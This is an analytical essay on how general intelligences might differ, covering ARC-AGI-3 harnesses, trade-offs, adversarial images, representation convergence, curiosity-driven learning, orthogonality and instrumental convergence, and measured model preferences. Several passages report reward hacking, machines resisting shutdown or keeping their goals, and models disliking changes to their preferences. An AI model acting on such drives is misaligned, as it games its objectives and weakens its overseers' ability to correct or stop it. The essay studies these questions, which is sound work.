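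The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models. The higher one comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which lets Astra use OpenAI's features for managing *context*, the material a model has in front of it when it chooses its next move. This material grows during a long game, and something has to determine what the model keeps. A player who loses track of which moves failed may have to try them all again. Better context management probably accounts for much of the gap, since the model was the same both times.

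The foundation treats Astra's 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, so that is the one to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.16. The 99.9 per cent score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. Neither score measures the other abilities in a capability profile, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

In March, ARC-AGI-3 would have added almost nothing to a study of the general factor, because every leading model scored close to zero. By September, the models' scores differed enough for the test to be useful. But researchers who include it will have to use the same harness for every model, because the choice of harness changes Astra's score by 37 percentage points, which is more than Claude Opus 5's entire score.

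## How could general intelligences differ in what they can do?

A different harness can change what the same model achieves. Machines with different bodies, memories and training could differ far more and still all count as general. In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman gave researchers a way to think about such differences when he wrote about the structure of "the space of possible minds".

### The space of possible minds

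*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes a space that covers the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that anyone could build.

Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and work out which mechanisms explain it, instead of drawing a single line between things with minds and things without. He expected to find many sharp divisions, because one extra mechanism can make a large difference. For example, a pocket calculator can run any program if it gains enough memory and an instruction to repeat steps until some condition holds. Sloman later distinguished the space of possible designs from the space of *niches*, the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A design that suits one niche may be useless in another, so comparing two designs usually reveals trade-offs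 and no overall winner.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. The number of minds doesn't show how much they differ, since a program that stores one extra number could count as a new mind. A useful comparison needs dimensions that affect what a mind can do.

Researchers have chosen very different dimensions for comparing minds. In a 2016 essay, Shanahan compared beings by how humanlike their behaviour is and how much capacity for consciousness they have. Neither measures what a being is good at. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists more dimensions, including scale, physical material, embodiment, time horizon, type of memory and goal-directedness. It places a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model in different regions of the resulting space, and argues that researchers shouldn't test them all with the same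 instruments.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) presents three maps: one mainly for living systems without neurons, one for brains and artificial agents, and one for combinations of people and AI. The first map's axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of growth and development, and it shows relative positions, not measured distances. On all three maps, known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues attribute these gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of what engineers can build. An empty region therefore doesn't show that a kind of mind is impossible. Engineers easily build wheeled vehicles, for example, even though no large animal rolls on wheels.

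### Where the differences come from

A system can't learn to tell two things apart if its senses give the same signal for both. Someone who sees only black-and-white photographs of red and green counters can't sort them by color if they are equally bright, however clever she is. Some fish detect electric fields in the water, which people can't do without instruments. Engineers could give a machine that sense, or a thousand thermometers spread across a city.

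Bodies can also help solve problems. The slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell with no neurons, can find a short path through a maze. It moves fluid through a network of tubes, and the tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker. Suppose two equally thick tubes connect two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The long tube resists the flow twice as much, so the short tube carries twice as much fluid. The short tube then thickens and carries a still larger share, until it is the main route. This route results from the way the mould's body grows within the walls that the experimenters built. As Solé and colleagues point out, the mould doesn't compute it from any internal picture of the maze.

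Shanahan (2024) notes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that people learn language by using it with others in a shared world, while a language model learns to predict text and has no body. This may help explain *Moravec's paradox*, an observation from 1988 that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, according to Scientific American, computers perform complex mathematical operations, but most robots struggle to fold laundry. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are.

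Working memory limits how much a mind can consider at once. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. A contract with 500 clauses has 124,750 pairs of clauses that might contradict each other, so a lawyer has to rely on notes and experience to find the contradictions. A language model can have the whole contract in its context, though models sometimes overlook details in long texts. People partly overcome their limit by grouping items. A chess master, for example, sees a king and the pieces guarding it as one unit. A machine that could keep track of every piece separately might never need the concept of such a unit, so minds with different working memories could form different ideas.

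A system can do some tasks only if it thinks fast enough. A car on a motorway travels about 7 metres in the quarter of a second that a driver takes to react, but would travel only 30 centimetres if the driver reacted in a hundredth of a second. A mind that thought a thousand times more slowly than a person would need about six weeks to do the thinking a person does in an hour. It could still write good history, but it couldn't hold a conversation or catch a ball.

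Machines also have an advantage over animals because engineers can copy them. Training one surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A trained network is a file of numbers, so a company can run a thousand copies the day after training ends. But the copies also share the same weaknesses. If five people each misjudge 10 per cent of cases, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. A majority vote among five identical copies with the same error rate would still be wrong 10 per cent of the time, because they all fail on the same cases.

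A user can also rewind a conversation with a language model. The model chooses each word at random from a range of likely ones, so Shanahan describes a conversation as a tree with possible continuations branching from every point. Software can start ten attempts from the same point and keep the best, while a person who makes a bad opening offer can't go back and undo it.

Most language models stop changing when their training ends. What a user tells the model lasts only while it is in the context or in a file that software can look up later. People keep learning as they work, so a new employee who makes a mistake on Monday may avoid it on Tuesday. But a fixed model has the advantage that if a hospital tests it in May, it will be using the same model in June, whereas a system that learns from every patient may have changed since anyone tested it.

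Two learners with the same design can have very different skills if they learned from different material. In Scientific American, cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan makes this point about people. Schoolchildren now learn to program and teenagers pass calculus, which would have been out of the question a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults of the past, who knew much more about growing and finding food. Machines could differ for the same reason. Two networks of identical design, one trained on weather records and the other on novels, would have almost no skills in common.

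A system's architecture, or how it is built, affects what it can learn easily. In his 2018 talk, Shanahan describes running DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from scratch and reached human level or better in many of them. But in Space Invaders, it moved its gun uselessly for hours before it improved, because it lacked a person's understanding of the game as objects that follow rules. Older *symbolic* programs had representations made of parts that could be combined in new ways. With words for ten colours and ten shapes, such a program can describe 100 objects, and 10,000 arrangements of one object on top of another. A system that couldn't recombine parts would have to learn each arrangement separately. Shanahan wanted to combine the two approaches. Language models have since become far better than DQN at recombining what they know, so an architecture's weakness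 may not be permanent.

### Can one system have every strength?

A machine that combines sharp senses, a huge memory, great speed and constant learning could be difficult to build. Alison Gopnik's observation that young children learn flexibly but plan poorly suggests why. Her experiments support the part about flexible learning. In one from 2014, children and adults had to work out which blocks set off a machine. When the evidence suggested that it took two blocks together, preschoolers were more likely than adults to accept this unusual rule.

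An example shows why flexibility and stability conflict. Suppose a village wants to estimate its average daily catch of fish, and the catch typically varies by about 10 kilos from day to day. Each evening, a learner moves its estimate part of the way towards that day's catch.

| | Moves halfway | Moves a tenth of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error while the average is steady | 5.8 kilos | 2.3 kilos |
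| Days to make up 90 per cent of a lasting change | 4 | 22 |

The learner that moves its estimate halfway toward each new observation adapts quickly when the fish leave, but one bad day can throw the estimate off, so it is a poor basis for planning next year's boats. The cautious learner is better for planning but takes three weeks to detect the change.

A machine with more memory could remove much of the conflict by running both learners and switching to the quick one when the catch had clearly changed. But if the catch is the only evidence, no amount of computing can reveal after a single poor day whether the fish have gone or the crew was unlucky. The machine has to wait for more evidence or risk guessing wrong. Even a much more powerful machine would face this part of the trade-off, just as it would still need to choose an inductive bias.

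Exploring has a similar drawback. Someone who tries a new restaurant every night will find the best one but will rarely eat there. Copying helps a machine here, because 99 copies can explore while one does the job. It doesn't help when the choice changes something that exists only once. For example, a town can't flood a valley for a reservoir and also see what would have happened if it had left the valley dry.

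Size and speed conflict because signals can't travel faster than light. Light takes about four hundredths of a second to travel the length of the Earth's diameter, so a mind spread across the planet couldn't use all its parts to make a decision in a hundredth of a second. Adding more computers wouldn't shorten the delay. A small local part could make quick decisions, but it couldn't draw on everything the rest of the mind knew.

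Other trade-offs mostly reflect a shortage of resources. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, a forum essay, points out that a general system can save effort by using the same internal representations for many subjects, but may also suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training destroys an old skill. For example, the earlier model with one adjustable number would lose task A completely if, after learning it, the model trained on task B alone. Larger networks forget less, and engineers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones.

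The fundamental trade-offs allow a machine to be better than people at everything, but not to be the best possible system for every purpose at once. For example, one machine could plan better than any adult and learn more flexibly than any child, while another that gave up some planning ability could learn even faster.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can rank intelligences fairly. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us when it does tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same underlying mechanisms. A pocket calculator gets the same answer to a sum as a person does, but by a different mechanism, so for that task it is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange.

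*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes human-*level* from human-*like* intelligence. A system that solves as many mathematics problems as people do, but by completely different methods, is human-level without being human-like. A system may be human-like even if it solves fewer problems than people do, as long as it makes the mistakes they make and is unsure where they are unsure.

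Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses in most respects, but that even an octopus has to find food and a mate and get around in the natural world. They regard AI systems as the strangest intelligences people have met, because these systems didn't evolve, have none of those needs and run on different material. But language models learn from human writing, and Shanahan thinks that their behaviour is very humanlike on the surface while what goes on underneath is "radically exotic". In his view, a model in a conversation plays a whole set of characters that fit what has happened so far, rather than one fixed character, and narrows the set as it produces more text.

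Chilson and Schwitzgebel developed their idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider's work on *savant systems*, which are AI systems that exceed people in at least one respect but fall well short of them in others. Schneider reserves "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a normal human's on ordinary cognitive tasks. She counts chatbots as savant systems, and says that even if all their weaknesses disappeared, their makers would have to "dumb down" some of their skills for them to count as strict AGI. People who expect machines to become just like us before they surpass us may therefore be surprised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution that many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the word "savant".

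This describes the uneven abilities in recent capability profiles well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from AI's, and that savant systems are much more likely than machines that beat us at nearly everything. Their argument for this is weaker, because a different design gives a machine different strengths but doesn't stop its weakest skill from rising above ours. Aeroplanes work differently from birds and still can't land on a twig, but they have overtaken birds in speed, height and load. Whether machines will likewise remain unable to match some human skill has to be settled case by case.

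Strange abilities may also be hard to notice. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models as alien minds, discusses a proposed "alien space of science", which contains research directions that make scientific sense but are unlikely to occur to existing research communities. Ordinary exams wouldn't measure a machine's ability to find these directions, because the people who write exams wouldn't know what to ask.

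### What an absurd mistake proves

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described a way to alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network mislabels it. Researchers call these *adversarial* images. They work because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a network sums evidence from 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by 1 per cent shifts the total by 0.0001. If an attacker changes every pixel in whichever direction favours "toy poodle", the total shifts by 1, which may be enough to make the network label a strawberry as a toy poodle. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01.

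In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that networks make such mistakes because they use real patterns in photographs that people can't see. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the networks understand nothing, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts that looks convincing only from the expected direction. Ilyas's team altered photographs so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and labelled them with the network's mistaken answers. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. But a new network trained only on these pictures still recognised many ordinary cats and dogs correctly, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about what is in a photograph.

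Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an error no human would make isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. They compare such errors to human optical illusions, which would look ridiculous to a creature that didn't experience them. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a single success, such as a high score on an IQ test, isn't enough to show that a system has general intelligence.

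The comparison with illusions is fair, but people can learn to correct for illusions. Someone who knows that two lines may only look unequal can measure them with a ruler. A system that could discover and check for its own blind spots would be in a similar position, while one that kept making the same mistake with complete confidence would have a more serious weakness. An odd error may also matter a great deal to someone who relies on the system, even if it is weak evidence of how general the system is. A self-driving car that mistakes one altered stop sign for a speed limit sign is dangerous however well it recognises everything else.

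Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider moral standing. If intelligence matters morally in its own right, a system that doesn't think like a human could still be intelligent in a morally significant way. If it matters only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience or membership in a moral community, that connection might not hold for a strange intelligence.

### Is general intelligence a single mechanism?

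In the forum essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that general intelligence is one mechanism, which a system either has or lacks, rather than the broad collection of abilities described so far, which different machines could have in different mixtures. Solé and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about cognition in general. Some researchers see a continuum from single cells to human reasoning, while others think cognition requires particular structures.

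Ruthenis offers two analogies. The first is computation, where a system that can run any program is universal and one that falls just short is in a different class, with no stage in between. The second is probability theory, which suggests that some abilities have only one correct form, because anything that reasons well from limited information has to follow its rules. He thinks the world forces a similar solution on any general mind. No mind can hold the whole world in detail, so it has to summarise, treating a crowd of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. These summaries follow their own rules, and a mind can't know in advance which ones it will need. It therefore has to be able to build a model of anything and plan with it straight away.

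Planning is the crucial part. Suppose you had forgotten noughts and crosses, and were told the rules and given an hour to think before a match. You would probably notice that the centre square is valuable without playing a single game, even in your head. According to Ruthenis, animals learn what a new fruit is and whether to eat it by tasting it, but people can work out how to use a new idea from its structure alone. A mind with this ability could fill almost any gap in its knowledge.

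Ruthenis thinks general minds could differ in computing power, working memory, how often they use the mechanism, how easily instinct overrides it, and how skilfully they direct it. But these are differences of degree. Like Deutsch, he thinks no subject is permanently beyond people, so no general mind could understand a subject that another never could. If he is right, many of the differences described above are like those between a fast computer and a slow one.

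A commenter who disagrees with Ruthenis accepts that universal computation has a sharp threshold, but replies that it is so low that even simple machines crossed it decades ago. People have since combined universal machines with planning in many ways, without any great leap in ability. The commenter thinks humans outperform other animals because language and culture let them pool what they learn over generations, and sees no need for an extra mechanism. Ruthenis answers that language and culture help only a mind that can already plan with unfamiliar concepts.

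The commenter explains more simply why human abilities grew so much over the past few thousand years, when brains hardly changed. Ruthenis can reply that a mechanism may take time to produce results, but this makes his theory harder to test. He even says that a weak general intelligence would be hard to tell from an advanced system without the mechanism. Still, his game example shows something that a long list of skills could leave out.

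*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* asks what would be missing if someone had every ability that AGI promises, spread over separate narrow systems. It compares a system with 1,000 skills that never transfer to anything new with one that has only 100 skills, each of which helps it learn something slightly different. Which is better depends on how long skills keep leading to new ones. If each skill has a 50 per cent chance of leading to another, each of the original 100 adds one more on average, and the second system ends up with about 200. At 90 per cent, each adds nine on average, and the system reaches about 1,000. If every skill always led to another, there would be no limit. A gradual change in how well learning transfers could therefore look like a sharp threshold, even without a special mechanism.

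### Do capable models come to represent the world in the same way?

Machines with different mechanisms might still come to represent the world similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they have different aims and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. In this hypothesis, pictures and text are like different shadows of one world, and better models represent that world more accurately.

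A network represents each thing it processes as a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether each item has the same neighbours, meaning the items with the most similar lists, in both. Suppose a language model puts "apple" closest to "pear" and "plum", while a vision model puts a photo of an apple closest to photos of a pear and a tomato. The models share one neighbour out of two, an overlap of 0.5. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models overlapped more with vision models. They suggest that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. But the overlap between language and vision reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

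In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. To correct for this, they measured how much similarity remained by chance when they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of an apple might be matched with another's of a bicycle. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models' representations still became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

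Researchers still disagree about what the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived it differ from those that didn't in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at neighbours or the whole arrangement. Networks process information in layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each offer 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers offer 1,600, so the best match expected by chance is higher for the deeper pair. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting this best-match score can itself make the trend towards overall convergence vanish, and they conclude that the question is open.

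Some critics accept the similarity but not the explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the pattern of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A defender can reply that they converge to an accurate model of that pattern, a more modest reading that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) considers. That paper also cautions that some of the similarity may reflect accidental correlations, and it recommends looking at how systems use their representations in tasks.

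Even complete convergence would leave most of the differences in ability described earlier. Two systems with the same concepts could still differ in perception, speed and memory. Convergence would mainly limit how strange a capable system's concepts could be, which counts against the idea that machines will see the world in ways we could never follow. But it would need to hold for machines that learned from very different data, and most models so far have learned from pictures and text that people chose to make.

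### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could test the hypothesis of shared representations by training one network on underwater sound and another on satellite images of the same sea. The hypothesis would gain support if the two networks became more alike as they became more capable, after correcting for size. A stricter test is *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to see whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results of actions, which researchers had hardly examined. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also predicts that whatever makes models more like one another should make them more like human brains. If highly capable networks with different training remained very different on these tests, that would be evidence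 of real diversity in how they represent the world.

Ruthenis offers evidence from animals for the single mechanism. If true generality did not exist, he would expect octopuses to do things that worked but that people could never understand, and much of the universe to be incomprehensible. Since people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing, he thinks human thought is fully general. The commenter replies that animals and the universe were incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand them slowly, with instruments and accumulated knowledge. LeCun's objection that people may not notice what they can't imagine also applies to this evidence.

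Machines offer a better test, because researchers can give a machine a new kind of problem with only the rules and some time to think. If Ruthenis is right, a system that gains the mechanism should improve at unfamiliar problems in unrelated fields at about the same time, and its remaining weaknesses should shrink when it gets more time or better notes. If general intelligence is instead a collection of abilities, progress should come field by field, and some weaknesses should persist until engineers fix each one separately. The steep rise in the best ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is the kind of jump Ruthenis would expect. But the benchmark covers only one family of puzzles, so it can't show whether the same models improved as sharply at other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

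## How could general intelligences differ in their priorities?

When researchers test a machine on unfamiliar problems, they choose the problems. A machine working on its own would have to choose what to work on, and two equally capable machines might choose very differently.

### Goals, attention and learning

A system's priorities include its *final goals*, which it pursues for their own sake, as well as what it attends to and what it chooses to learn. These can vary separately. Two museum guards might both want to prevent theft, but one watches the doors and reads about alarms, while the other watches visitors' hands and reads about forgery. A burglar has the opposite goal, but he watches the doors and reads about alarms just as the first guard does.

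Tests of intelligence mostly don't measure priorities. In Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, the reward comes from the environment, so an agent that pursued its own goals would get a low score. Developers choose most of what today's language models learn, because they pick the training data. An AI agent that runs its own experiments, or decides which papers to read, has more control over what it learns.

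### How priorities shape skills

Suppose three robots are identical except for what earns them a reward. Each starts by making 16 mistakes an hour at sorting parcels and 16 at tying knots, and a day's practice at either task halves the mistakes it makes there. The robots can also spend the day guessing what will come next in the static on an old television. They make 20 mistakes an hour at this, and practice doesn't help, because static has no pattern to learn.

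One robot earns a reward for every parcel it sorts. Another earns a reward for improving, so each day it picks the activity where it expects its mistakes to fall most. The last earns a reward for being surprised, so it picks the activity where it makes the most mistakes. This is how they have spent their time after eight days, and how many mistakes they now make:

| Rewarded for | Days on parcels | Days on knots | Days on static | Mistakes an hour, parcels | Mistakes an hour, knots |
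|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels sorted | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 16 |
| Improvement | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The robots could all have learned the same things, but one has become a specialist, one has become a generalist, and one compulsively watches television. More time wouldn't remove these differences, because the parcel robot has no reason ever to pick up a rope.

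Researchers have seen similar effects in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a game. *Intrinsic motivation* is a reward that the learner generates for itself, for example when it fails to predict what happens. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley gave a program only this kind of reward in Super Mario Bros. It learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level with no reward for making progress.

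In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tried the same approach in 54 games and other simulated environments, and their programs often learned to play well without any reward from the score. One reason is that dying usually sends the player back to the start, which the program can already predict, so a program rewarded for novelty gains more by staying alive.

Curiosity makes the most difference when ordinary rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, scored zero because it almost never stumbled on a reward it could learn from. Burda and colleagues rewarded another program for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. It beat the average human score, and its best run found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But once it had collected all the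 points it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers thought such dangerous situations still earned the bonus because the program had rarely been in them.

Burda's team also put a television in a virtual maze and let the program change the channel. The program then took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, because the unpredictable pictures kept rewarding it, just as the static kept rewarding the third robot.

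A reward from the task can also produce odd skills. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, but it never finished the race.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. Under his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis doesn't restrict its position on a perpendicular axis.

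Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He argues that an agent can use this skill for any goal. A simple chess program, for instance, looks ahead and picks the move that leads to the position with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program will search just as carefully for the best way to lose.

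Bostrom also warns against judging the range of possible goals by the range among people. He thinks even people as different as Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. An AI needn't care about any of these. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks an AI with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human values.

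Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a clever machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis doesn't require every goal to be reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

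The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a defence of Bostrom, draws the same comparison and suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency", which has fewer associations with wisdom. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them.

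The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and motives are possible, but some combinations may still be much more likely than others. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that the combinations are possible and then arguing as if intelligence and motives were unrelated in practice, which it says exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. For example, a robot that seeks only surprise will never learn to tie knots by itself, but an engineer could copy the all-round robot's skills into a machine that cares only about static.

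The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks current training methods also give the thesis some support. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he points out that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximising more or less any reward, including a pointless one, as long as the reward isn't too rare. The boat program is a good example. But he leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system a wide range of complex, real-world skills. The boat program learned only to go in circles, so it's weak evidence about a general intelligence.

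### Different goals, similar means

Machines with very different final goals might still behave alike for a long time. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

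For example, suppose a fault gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good each day, and the machine could repair the fault in a day. If its goal takes ten days, its chance of finishing without a repair is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If it makes the repair first, only that day is risky, so its chance rises to 90 per cent. This is true whether the goal is to count sand, calculate pi or cure a disease. But if the goal takes only one day, the chance is 90 per cent either way, and making the repair first would only delay the machine.

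So the strength of these reasons depends on the goal, and Bostrom points out that it also depends on the situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken all the resources within reach.

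An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring equipment to check that there are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or the agent had something better to do.

Instrumental convergence therefore limits differences in priorities most among machines with long-term goals, few rivals and a lot of freedom to act. Their behaviour could still be hard to predict, since a clever machine might find ways of getting resources that nobody had thought of. Shared priorities could also bring machines into conflict. A machine that calculates pi and one that cures diseases might both need the same power station.

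### Could a general intelligence question its goals?

People who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity usually claim that it would be beyond human control and that it could have any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that each claim is true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The AI would be beyond our control because it had *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. It could have any goal only if it had *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. People can also question their goals, so it seems that a machine with more general intelligence than ours could too.

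AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it could win more often if it had more electricity, or if nobody could turn it off. To realise this, the computer has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider whether winning at chess is so important. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. They think it's arbitrary to assume that a machine could have the thought "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some things are more important than me winning".

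This is a good objection to a machine that can think about everything except its own goal. But in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that a machine could think about its goal and still keep it. He imagines a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes a goal better. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing its goal would usually be a mistake.

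Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A very intelligent machine could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject it because it's false. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. But if the machine takes "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins", and killing everyone wouldn't reduce its wins, it would conclude that the claim is false.

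Dung argues that a superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and give excellent moral advice, but have no goal of following it. This is because the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, and he counts an understanding of morality as part of intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intelligence and goals may be harder to separate in practice, because learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be bound up with learning to respond to other features. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If he's right, most ways of building a general intelligence might give it some moral sensitivity.

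A machine might have to become moral if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them will be motivated to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first claim, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third. But Dung argues that the third claim wouldn't protect anyone. Philosophers who accept it usually say that someone who claims killing is wrong, but feels no reluctance to kill, isn't making a real moral judgement. If a machine turned everyone into paperclips while insisting that doing so was wrong, they would conclude only that it wasn't making a real moral judgement either.

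The replies are convincing for a machine with one clear, fixed goal. Häggström concedes that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have such a goal. People seem to have several goals, often unclear ones, and can use some of them to criticise others. A general machine might be like this too, and then reflection could change its goals a great deal.

But being able to reconsider a goal doesn't determine what will replace it. Suppose two machines care about both wildlife and cheap food, and each realises that these goals conflict. One cares slightly more about wildlife, so it gives up on cheap food, while the other does the opposite. Both reflected on their goals and revised them, and they now differ more than before.

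Häggström, who credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests asking how many different goals such reflection could lead to. A machine could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, while every machine would end up with the same one if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a few possible end points, and a machine's starting goals would determine which one it reached. Some machines might never settle on a goal. Müller and Cannon may be right that general intelligences would question their goals, but to conclude that the machines would agree, Müller and Cannon would also need to show that this questioning leads to the same goal.

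### What do today's models prefer?

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair several times, and in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then tried to predict each model's choices by giving every outcome a *utility*, a number representing how much the model values it.

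The statistical model gives each outcome an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. If one outcome's average is 1 higher than another's and their variances add up to 1, the AI should choose the higher one about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger models' choices fitted this pattern better and contained fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

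Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which their strongest preferences were reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents will want to keep their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

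More recent models also make consistent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of their choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average. The paper then used the resulting preference rankings in experiments on the models' behaviour, and found that the preferences failed to act as incentives.

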